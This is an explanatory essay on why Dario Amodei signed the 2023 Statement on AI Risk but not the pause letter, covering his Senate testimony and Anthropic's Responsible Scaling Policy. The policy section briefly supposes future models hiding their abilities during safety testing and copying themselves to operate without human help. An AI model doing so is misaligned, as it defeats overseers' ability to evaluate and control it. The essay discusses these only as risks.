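# Dario Amodei and the 2023 Statement on AI Risk: why he signed it and not the pause letter

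## What did the two open letters of 2023 say, and which did Amodei sign?

In the spring of 2023, two open letters about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) circulated among researchers and technology executives. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), better known as the pause letter, called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed about ten weeks later and consists of one sentence about the risk of human extinction. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, signed the Statement but not the pause letter.

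Amodei trained as a physicist and joined OpenAI in 2016. He became its vice president of research and helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of the language models from which OpenAI later developed ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several former colleagues. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told the US Senate in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) that the founders believed AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps starting within a decade.

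By the time of the letters, Anthropic was itself building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It introduced its chatbot Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4 and eight days before the date on the pause letter. In May, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind met President Biden and Vice President Harris to talk about AI regulation. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), by Kevin Roose of the New York Times, describes the meeting and counts the three men's companies among the leaders of the field. Any halt to the largest training runs would have affected a handful of companies, including Anthropic.

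### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. According to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting the heads of several AI-focused organisations and two scientists: Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The other signers had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

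The pause letter's central demand was that all AI laboratories immediately pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and it had to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The pause was unconditional, meaning that it would begin at once regardless of any test result. It was also narrow, since companies could keep selling their existing systems and most AI research could continue.

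The signers justified the pause by pointing to an "out-of-control race" among laboratories to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could understand or reliably control. They asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, whether we should automate away even the fulfilling jobs or develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us, and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. Unelected technology leaders, they wrote, must not make these decisions. They also quoted OpenAI, which had recently suggested that "at some point" the most advanced projects might need independent review before training and a limit on the growth of their computing power. The signers agreed and wrote that this point had arrived.

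The pause letter proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, settle who is liable for harm caused by AI, and fund safety research with public money.

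The pause letter did not say how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, so that a pause could apply above some threshold, but it gave no number. Read literally, the letter allowed any laboratory with a weaker system to keep training until it matched GPT-4. The letter also set no clear end point for the pause. It asked for at least six months, and the institute conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer".

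Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March, and two days later Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800. The total eventually passed 30,000. The earliest lists were unreliable because someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. The institute then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

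Few of those signatories worked at the companies that would have had to pause, as Roose noted in May. In the first weeks after publication, people pressing the laboratories to state their views on a pause went through the signatures. They found seven research scientists and engineers from DeepMind, nobody from Anthropic, and one supposed OpenAI researcher whose identity they could not establish. The count was informal and the list was still growing, so it is good evidence only about the early weeks.

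The Future of Life Institute nevertheless thought the leading laboratories were sympathetic. It said the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had acknowledged the risks and called for regulation, and it believed they would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue. This belief was a guess, and the institute cited no remark by Amodei or anyone else at Anthropic to support it.

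### The Statement

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, released the Statement on 30 May 2023. Its full text is 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

David Krueger, then an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence in place of a longer letter. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the aim was to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about which risks mattered or what to do about them. He said the organisers had decided against attaching a long list of proposed measures because it would dilute the message. In a short preamble, the Center said it wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show the experts who took those risks seriously how many others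 did too. Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then expressed such worries only in private.

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release. The organisers first showed the text to a few prominent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton. It then reached the large laboratories, where some employees signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified every signer by email or through personal contact.

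The release went much further than the sentence. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signers had agreed only that the two deserve the same level of attention, without saying how likely either is. Hendrycks also used the release to call for guardrails, new institutions and global action, which were not in the sentence that Amodei and the others signed.

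Amodei's name is fifth on the Center for AI Safety's list, after Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Altman. The list gives his title as "CEO, Anthropic" and puts him under "AI Scientists", while Altman appears under "Other Notable Figures". The press release and Roose's article of the same day both include Amodei, so he signed at the outset.

Five more of Anthropic's founders are on the list: Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. In a 2025 comparison of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute named only four Anthropic signers and left out McCandlish and Brown, but the Center's list has both. At least nine other people with an Anthropic affiliation also signed. One was Nicholas Joseph, who led the pretraining team. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and it is the kind of work the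 proposed pause would have interrupted. The list doesn't give signing dates, so some of these colleagues may have signed after 30 May.

### The two texts compared

| | Pause letter (22 March 2023) | Statement (30 May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about risk | AI "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", from propaganda and lost jobs to loss of control | AI poses a risk of human extinction |
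| Action demanded | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4; write shared safety protocols; build up regulation | Make reducing the risk a global priority |
| Who must act | All AI laboratories; governments if the laboratories fail to | Nobody in particular |
| Deadline | Start immediately, last at least six months | None |
| Enforcement | A pause that outsiders can verify, with a government moratorium as the fallback | None |

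As the first row shows, the Statement describes the danger more bluntly. The word "extinction" does not occur in the body of the pause letter, where the nearest equivalents are the questions about nonhuman minds that might replace us and about losing control of civilisation. So Amodei signed the starker description of the danger and not the milder one. But the Statement gives no probability or timescale, so a person who put the chance of extinction at one per cent could sign it, as could a person who put it at fifty.

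The Statement has nothing to match the letter's entries further down the table. It says what "should be a global priority" but doesn't require anyone to do anything. A chief executive could sign it on 30 May and either start training a larger model the next day or shut down his laboratory without contradicting it. Someone who believed that the best protection was for a careful company to stay at the front could sign too. Signing it commits a person only to an opinion. If Amodei later said that extinction from AI was not worth worrying about, critics could fairly cite the Statement against him, but they could not use it to show that he had promised to slow down, accept regulation, or publish anything.

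The pause letter was not binding either. Its signers "call on" laboratories to pause, with no penalty for refusing, and say that governments should otherwise impose a moratorium, without specifying which governments. No laboratory paused. If they had done so on the date of the letter, the six-month pause would have been less than half over when the Statement came out.

A professor who signed the pause letter was asking other people to stop work, but Amodei ran one of the few companies to which the demand applied. If he had signed, any larger training run at Anthropic in the following six months would have been a public embarrassment. Signing the Statement carried no such risk for him or anyone else.

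### Who signed both, and who signed only one

Bengio and Russell, who had advised on the pause letter, signed both documents, as did Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, two founders of the Future of Life Institute. They plainly saw the two texts as compatible.

Altman and Hassabis signed only the Statement, as Amodei did. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Bill Gates, who had publicly declined to sign the letter, also signed the Statement. Hinton too signed only the Statement, but David Meyer explained in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) that he was holding back from criticising any company while he still worked at Google, so his absence from the March letter is weak evidence of what he thought of a pause.

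Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, whose names led most coverage of the pause letter, did not sign the Statement, and neither did any leader from Meta. Meyer suspected that the Statement's lack of detail was a large part of its appeal to company leaders such as Altman and Daniela Amodei, because it left their future options open. He inferred this from the text and quoted neither of them on why they had signed. His article does not mention Dario Amodei.

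Two heads of AI companies signed both letters: Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. So running an AI company did not rule out signing the pause letter. But Roose singled out the chief executives of three other companies as leaders of the field, and none of them had signed it.

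## How did Amodei explain his choice in 2023?

No known remark by Amodei from 2023 compares the two documents or explains why he signed only the Statement. He told the US Senate in July that he had signed it, and in October he said on a podcast that a pause made little sense to him. His written testimony does not mention the pause letter, and the podcast passage that people later quoted does not name it. If he did discuss the letter directly, it was most likely in a two-minute segment earlier in the same episode, titled "Should we pause AI progress?". His reasons for not signing therefore have to be inferred, although he said a good deal that year about the risks, slowing down and what he wanted instead.

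### His remarks on the Statement and on pausing

Amodei appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with Bengio and Russell on 25 July 2023, two months after signing the statement. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said that he and other chief executives and academics had signed it, and described it as calling long-term AI risks "a challenge humanity should not neglect". This is milder than the statement itself, which mentions extinction and compares AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war. He thought these risks were "at least potentially real" but too abstract and distant for lawmakers to tackle directly, and he suggested working on nearer dangers first, as practice. He asked the senators to concentrate on the misuse of AI over the next two or three years, especially its use to make biological weapons.

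The remark on pausing comes from The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), released on 6 October. Amodei was explaining the Responsible Scaling Policy, safety rules that Anthropic (2023) had adopted for its own models in September. He described two extremes. Some people wanted to build and release everything as fast as possible. Others found the technology very frightening, and the most extreme version of their view was that everyone should stop building it, indefinitely or for a set period. He had "some sympathy" for the frightened side, but neither extreme made much sense to him.

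The "set period" probably referred to the pause letter, the best-known proposal of that kind. If so, the description was unfair, because it grouped a six-month halt to the largest training runs with giving up the technology for good.

Critics soon shortened the remark. Leahy, the head of Conjecture who signed both letters, wrote with Gabe that Amodei had framed a moratorium as "the most extreme version of an extreme position". The paraphrase is close to what Amodei said, and he did use the word "extreme" both times, but it omits that he sympathized with the people who wanted to stop and that he also called the opposite camp extreme.

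### How large he thought the danger was

On 10 July, at a Fortune conference in Utah, the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei how worried people should be about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity as a whole. According to the transcript, Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei sorted the risks by when they would arrive. Bias and misinformation were already here. In a couple of years, models that were better at science and engineering could help people do very bad things they couldn't do before. Later, models would gain agency, the ability to act on the internet or through a robot rather than only write text, and might then be hard to stop or control. He placed existential risk at the extreme end of that last category. He considered it real but told the audience not to "freak out", because it was not going to happen tomorrow.

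But he expected the technology to move quickly. In his testimony he estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that training algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly six- to twentyfold a year.

Amodei's evidence for the medium-term danger came from biology. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether language models could supply the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, the ones that Google and textbooks do not cover. Models at the time could supply some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from this that there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years if developers added no safeguards.

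At the end of the Fortune interview, Kahn asked Amodei whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei guessed that things would go "really well" but saw a "maybe 10% or 20%" risk that "this will go wrong". Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, reported the same figure that day. Amodei did not say what would count as going wrong, or by when. He had just been discussing everything from biased chatbots to the end of humanity, so the figure could cover a wide range of bad outcomes. He gave it off the cuff, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a careful forecast.

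A second figure comes from the October podcast, which has a segment headed "Probability of AI Catastrophe". A reader commenting on Leahy and Gabe's essay reported that Amodei had implied a chance of 10 to 25 per cent. The reader pointed out that Amodei had given no timeframe and no criteria for judging whether the prediction had come true. It was also unclear whether the estimate accounted for Anthropic's own actions.

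Neither figure is a probability of extinction, because a catastrophe can be far smaller than that. In its September policy, Anthropic used the word for events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and noted that some could be much worse. Amodei may not have had that definition in mind on the podcast, but anyone who quotes him as giving a 10 or 25 per cent chance that AI kills everyone is attributing to him a claim he is not known to have made.

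### Why he kept building, and when he would slow down

At the start of his testimony, Amodei asked why anyone should develop AI if its risks were so severe, and he gave three reasons. First, he said, the benefits would be profound if developers could control the risks, such as faster treatments for cancer and other diseases, and cheaper energy. Second, if the United States gave up the technology, it would hand it to adversaries who do not share its values. Third, the best protections against powerful AI often require powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop them and to warn others of what is coming. In his spoken remarks, included in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he added that he would not have founded Anthropic if he did not believe the benefits could outweigh the risks.

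These reasons for not abandoning AI apply less well to a six-month pause. Most of the benefits would still arrive, half a year late. The argument about adversaries counts against a pause in America alone, but the pause proposed in the letter was meant to cover all key actors. Amodei could have replied that an agreement among them was impossible, particularly with China, but he did not make that argument in his testimony.

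The third answer is more relevant. If researchers can only learn how to make powerful models safe by working on them, a pause on training stronger models also delays some of the safety research. The length of the delay depends on how much they could still learn from existing models. The pause letter proposed spending the six months on safety protocols, which assumes that there was plenty of useful work to do without a stronger model.

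Amodei accepted that AI development might have to slow down. He recommended that the government require every new and more powerful model to pass safety tests at regular checkpoints during training and before release. He told the senators that developers found AI systems hard to control even when they made safety a priority, so there was "a real possibility" that strict standards would cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped that the standards would instead push companies to compete on safety. He also wanted tighter control of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, partly to give the United States "breathing room" to impose tough rules on its own companies without losing its lead.

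This is the strongest evidence that his disagreement with the pause letter was about the kind of slowdown. He told Congress that AI development might have to slow substantially, but he wanted the timing to depend on the results of safety tests.

### Anthropic's position before the pause letter

Anthropic had set out its thinking in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), two weeks before the date on the pause letter. The document has no named author, so it shows what Amodei's company had committed itself to, not necessarily his own view on every point. It starts from the premise that nobody knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, and it describes three scenarios.

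In the optimistic scenario, existing methods of training models to behave well are largely sufficient, and the main remaining problems are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" and nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI.

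Before the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause, Anthropic had considered a halt as part of its pessimistic scenario. It wrote that its role in that scenario would be to gather evidence that safety techniques could not prevent disaster and to raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could stop the development of dangerous systems. If the situation were only close to hopeless, it might instead work on safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime".

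Anthropic did not think the time had come for a pause. It said that the systems available in March 2023 posed no imminent concern. It also argued that safety researchers needed access to frontier models, because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods worked only on large models. If the most careful developers held back too much, they would be studying systems far behind the ones that mattered. Yet the company admitted that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries instead of years or decades.

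In the same document, Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, and that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. It concluded that developers should act as though they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they had enough evidence that they were not. A supporter of the pause letter could have read that as an argument for stopping first and gathering evidence afterwards. Anthropic took it as a reason to keep building and studying models, because it expected to get the evidence from them.

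Anthropic also announced that it would soon commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. The idea behind the Responsible Scaling Policy was therefore at least two weeks older than the pause letter, so Anthropic cannot have invented it as a reply.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the policy on 19 September 2023, three days before a six-month pause begun on the letter's date would have ended. It drew on a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, were developing. That November, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Amodei traced the policy to the difficulty of measuring AI risks.

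The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Level 1 covers harmless systems, such as a program that only plays chess. Level 2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are not yet reliable enough to add much to what a search engine offers. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. A model reaches level 3 if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. The threshold for the second condition was a 50 per cent success rate on a list of set tasks. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, but it promised to do so before training any level 3 model.

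To find out when a model was approaching the next level, Anthropic promised to test it after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. At the growth rates Amodei had given the Senate, a fourfold increase would take about six to ten months. Anthropic would also test every three months, in case new techniques had made an existing model more capable. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the danger level, so a model that narrowly passed one check could have a fourfold increase before the next and still be below that level.

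Each level required certain safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to secure the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and a hostile state could do so only at significant expense. Before deploying the model, Anthropic had to have leading experts try to get seriously dangerous help from it and fail.

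If a test gave a warning and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. What followed depended on the findings:

- If the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to the next level, Anthropic would write better tests and update the policy before continuing.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put the safeguards for storing such a model in place.
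- If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to its weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would consider deleting them.

The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a later document for the British government, Anthropic described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

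The policy left Anthropic ways out of its promise. Anthropic designed the tests, ran them and decided whether a warning was a false alarm. Its board could amend the policy after consulting a second governing body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company also reserved the right to loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic later weakened the promise, as the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* records.

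### A conditional pause instead of an unconditional one

The policy committed Anthropic to pause only if a model reached a stated level of danger before the matching safeguards existed. The pause letter called for a halt whether or not anyone had shown that the next model was dangerous. Under the policy, Anthropic could keep training until tests showed a reason to stop, and it had no such reason on the day it published the policy.

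The two also differ in how a pause would end. The letter set a minimum of six months, whereas Anthropic's pause would last until the safeguards were ready, which might take a week or many years. Anthropic saw an advantage in requiring a company to solve the safety problem before it resumed training, and the company could use its existing models to help. If other frontier laboratories adopted similar rules, those that solved safety problems fastest would gain a competitive advantage. In September 2023, though, the policy bound only Anthropic.

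Unlike a halt on a fixed date, a conditional pause also depends on tests catching the danger in time. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, and that a level 4 model might be aware enough to hide its abilities during testing.

Amodei most likely left the pause letter unsigned because he thought it came too early and tied the halt to a date instead of a danger. His testimony and his company's documents from before and after the letter support this. There is less evidence that he rejected the letter because he expected rivals or foreign governments to ignore it. He worried about losing ground to adversaries, but he did not say in his testimony whether he would have accepted a pause that bound all of them.

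## Is it consistent to warn of extinction and decline a pause?

PC Gamer expressed a common reaction to the Statement in its headline, *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*. Critics object that if company leaders really believe their product might kill everyone, they should stop making it. Amodei is more exposed to this objection than most signers because he had passed up a chance to support a halt two months earlier.

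### From "global priority" to "pause now"

The objection skips several steps. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
2. People who can reduce such a risk should take any measure that does so, unless it costs too much or rules out a better one.
3. A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, starting in March 2023, would have reduced the risk.
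4. That halt would not have cost too much or ruled out a better measure.
5. So the laboratories should have paused, and Amodei should have signed the pause letter.

By signing the Statement, Amodei accepted only the first premise. The third is a prediction about how laboratories, governments and foreign rivals would behave, and the Statement makes no such prediction. Someone can think that pandemics deserve global priority and still oppose a particular travel ban because it would come too late or push travellers onto unmonitored routes. Similarly, Amodei could sign the Statement and reject the pause without contradicting himself.

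That is a low bar, though, since a chief executive who rejected every proposed safety measure would also clear it. It matters more whether Amodei had good grounds for doubting the third or fourth premise. His remarks mostly concern the fourth, since he preferred a halt that depended on test results.

### A worked example

Suppose, with figures invented purely for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 15 per cent if nobody pauses. If every laboratory pauses, the risk falls to 12 per cent, because safety researchers gain time. If only the careful laboratories pause, it rises to 18 per cent, because the careless ones take the lead. Let *p* be the chance that a pause, once it starts, includes everyone. The expected risk, in per cent, is then

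12*p* + 18(1 − *p*) = 18 − 6*p*

With these figures, the pause lowers expected risk below 15 only if *p*, the probability of full compliance, is more than one half. Two people could agree on all three risks and fear extinction equally, but still disagree about the pause because only one of them expects laboratories to comply.

The threshold is sensitive to the inputs. If a full pause reduced the risk only to 14 per cent, full compliance would have to be more than 75 per cent likely. If a partial pause raised the risk only to 16 per cent, a likelihood above 25 per cent would be enough. If a partial pause did no harm at all, any chance of full compliance would justify trying.

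Signing a letter is also different from starting a pause, because everyone may ignore the letter. Suppose it has a 2 per cent chance of producing a full pause, an 8 per cent chance of producing a partial one and a 90 per cent chance of producing none. The expected risk is then 15.18 per cent, only slightly above the original 15. Someone who thought the publicity would reduce the risk by at least 0.2 percentage points could reasonably sign, even if they thought a pause was unlikely and a partial one would be harmful.

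Nobody knows the values of these inputs. The benefit of a full pause depends on how much safety work researchers could do in six months without stronger models. The harm of a partial pause depends on who would carry on and how far behind they were. The chance of compliance depends on China, commercial rivalry, and whether anyone could check for violations. The 2023 debate about the letter was mostly about these questions.

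### Why others signed only the Statement

Altman and Hassabis also signed the statement but not the pause letter, and they explained their choices more directly than Amodei did. There is no evidence that Amodei shared their reasons.

Altman criticized the pause letter at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 2023. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4. He also thought the letter had left out the safety problems in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. According to Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson*, he agreed with parts of the letter and said OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety between training and release. But he did not think the letter was "the optimal way to address" safety.

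His complaint has some force, since the letter gave no measure of what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. It is odd coming from someone who then signed a sentence with no technical content, as Meyer pointed out, though the Statement had less need of a definition because it did not call for anyone to stop anything. Cost alone does not explain Altman's refusal either. In May he told the Senate that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within the next six months, as The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reported.

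In Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Hassabis says of the pause letter, "I didn't sign because a six-month moratorium doesn't help." He thought that only the signers would have stopped, but a useful pause would need the whole world, including China. He also asked who would have monitored it.

He also thought a pause could make things worse. He imagined a ten-year moratorium during which chips and data centres kept improving. When it ended, a gifted programmer at home might have as much computing power as a data centre does now. A race among a few companies whose leaders know each other would become a race among "random actors".

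This last objection is much weaker against the pause proposed in the letter. At the rate Amodei gave the Senate, chips double in speed every one to two years. That makes them about 32 to 1,000 times faster after ten years, but only about 20 to 40 per cent faster after six months. Hassabis's scenario becomes a serious worry only if the pause lasts for years, which was possible because the proposal was for "at least" six months.

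Hinton is a useful comparison because he had just left Google and no longer had an employer to protect. In May 2023 he said that AI was an existential risk, close enough to deserve a lot of work and money right away, and that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", as Fortune (2023) reported. In an interview carried by Connecticut Public (2023), he said that if the research did not happen in America, it would happen in China. In remarks reported by MIT Sloan, he said that stopping AI development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect this given the competition between companies and between countries. In the worked example's terms, Hinton set *p* close to zero.

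### The case for the letter

The Future of Life Institute argued that no laboratory wants to stop alone, so a public commitment by all of them would relieve the competitive pressure on each. Its letter also asked for a pause by all key actors, so someone who feared a partial pause could sign without asking for one. Amodei could have signed and added that Anthropic would stop when OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. This weakens any defence of his choice that rests on the danger of pausing alone.

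The institute argued that six months was too short for foreign rivals to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a system they can't control. The first point is plausible for a six-month pause, but the institute also expected the governance work to take longer, and every extension would give rivals more time.

The institute's main precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had halted some experiments because of possible hazards, and at the conference they agreed on which to prohibit and how to do the others safely. The field went on to make huge progress. Asilomar shows that researchers can stop and restart. But those scientists worked mostly in universities and public institutes and weren't competing to sell a product, so the precedent is weaker evidence of whether AI companies would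 stop.

No laboratory paused, but the letter's supporters claimed other successes. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credited the letter with starting a global conversation, and listed a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. These came after the letter, but it is hard to say how much the letter caused them, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming politicians at the same time.

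### The charges against Amodei

Some critics saw the Statement as advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) cited its columnist Brian Merchant's argument from March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected a link with the companies' calls for regulation. The article noted that social media firms had once asked for rules and then gained a say in writing them.

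The best reply to the charge that the Statement advertised AI is that many of its signers had nothing to sell. The Center for AI Safety listed philosophers, legal scholars, physicists and pandemic scientists among them. Meyer (2023) reported in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that the linguist Emily Bender had also accused the pause letter of "unhinged A.I. hype" that helped companies sell their products. If both documents advertised AI, the charge can't explain why Amodei signed one and not the other. The Statement may still have been good publicity for Anthropic, but a sincere warning can also promote a product, and the critics produced no evidence about Amodei's own motives.

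Bender and others also objected that talk of extinction distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. An opinion piece in Undark predicted that "mitigating" extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science laboratories, which would cost very little compared with repairing the damage to jobs, equality and the environment. The pause letter had drawn the same criticism from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who said that it did nothing about misinformation, the unpaid use of artists' work or leaks of personal data.

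One reply came from the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, who signed the Statement even though it might draw attention away from his own cause. He told Meyer that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and that he hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time. The critics did not show that attention to extinction had reduced attention to anything else. But the charge of distraction is partly right about Amodei, who asked the Senate to concentrate on biological weapons although he said bias and misinformation were already here.

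The charge of self-interest is harder to dismiss. Anthropic sold access to its models and needed better ones to compete, so Amodei had a financial reason to think a pause unwise. The technology journalist Natasha Lomas made this point about OpenAI in a passage quoted in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023). She argued that a pause would have threatened the company's lead, whereas signing the Statement only meant lobbying policymakers to reduce risks.

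The argument is weaker for a company that was behind. A laboratory with a model weaker than GPT-4 could have spent the six months catching up with OpenAI. If that was Anthropic's position in the spring of 2023, a pause that everyone observed might have helped it. Hinton also rejected the pause, and he did not run an AI company. His example shows that a person could reach the same view without Amodei's incentives, though it does not show that Amodei was disinterested.

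Leahy and Gabriel Alfour made a more personal accusation in October 2023. They said that many people working on AI safety privately believed progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly asked for something milder because they thought a halt was infeasible and feared looking extreme. Leahy and Alfour called this lying. They said it also weakened the case for a halt, because when they argued for one, people told them that they were a minority even among safety experts and pointed to the experts' support for policies like Anthropic's. Amodei's remark about extremes was one of their examples.

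The known evidence does not support the accusation that Amodei lied, because nobody has produced a private remark in which he favoured a halt. A commenter on the essay argued more narrowly that if Amodei thought the chance of catastrophe was 10 to 25 per cent, he should have told the Senate. The commenter could not make sense of his position without guessing at beliefs he had not stated. This criticism is fair, because Amodei warned the senators that a substantial slowdown might be necessary but gave them no probability.

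The practical complaint is that moderates, even sincere ones, can make a halt harder to win by offering politicians something easier. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defended the moderate route the same month. He is Dario Amodei's brother-in-law, married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and he disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

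In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) openly said what Leahy and Alfour wanted people to say. If it were up to him, the world would pause at once, possibly for decades, under regulation that also covered new chips and better algorithms. He put the risk of a world run by AI with the wrong goals at 10 to 90 per cent if development continued on its current path. But he feared that campaigning for a pause would produce only a partial one. Researchers might move to countries without a ban, or the most cautious people might drop out while others raced ahead. A ban on large training runs alone might end in a sudden burst of progress, a concern similar to Hassabis's about hardware.

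Karnofsky therefore supported promises to pause under stated conditions. People who thought the danger was distant, or who cared most about staying ahead of other countries, could accept such promises, and a broad coalition would make good regulation easier to pass. He added that people who agree that certain conditions justify a pause can still believe that others do too.

Karnofsky's post supports Amodei less than it first appears to. He thought, with very low confidence, that an American moratorium on training runs above the current level would probably be good even without international enforcement, because of the signal it would send. He also believed that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models, which weakens Anthropic's argument that safety work needs ever stronger ones. One reader asked how far Karnofsky's conflicts of interest explained his preference for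 company policies over a pause. The arguments can be judged without answering that question, but his support for Anthropic is not independent. Karnofsky, Leahy and Alfour had only their own impressions of how moderate proposals affect support for a halt.

### What people meant by signing

All these charges depend on a signature being a reliable guide to what the signer believed. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, tested this for the pause letter by asking people why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed the first hundred signers with public email addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions (26 per cent). They spoke to 21 people, and the others filled in questionnaires.

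Almost none of the 37 signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it was the wrong step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another signer had not read the whole letter. They agreed that AI development was moving too fast, and they wanted to alert regulators and the public or to give companies an excuse to be careful.

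Struckman and Kupiec admitted that their sample was very small and biased, and people with doubts may have been keener to explain themselves. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate the views of all 30,000 signers. But the interviews show that some serious researchers signed the letter without expecting a pause or even wanting one. Musk also said in June that he hadn't thought anyone would agree to a pause and had signed "for the record", as Fortune (2023) reported. Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies either.

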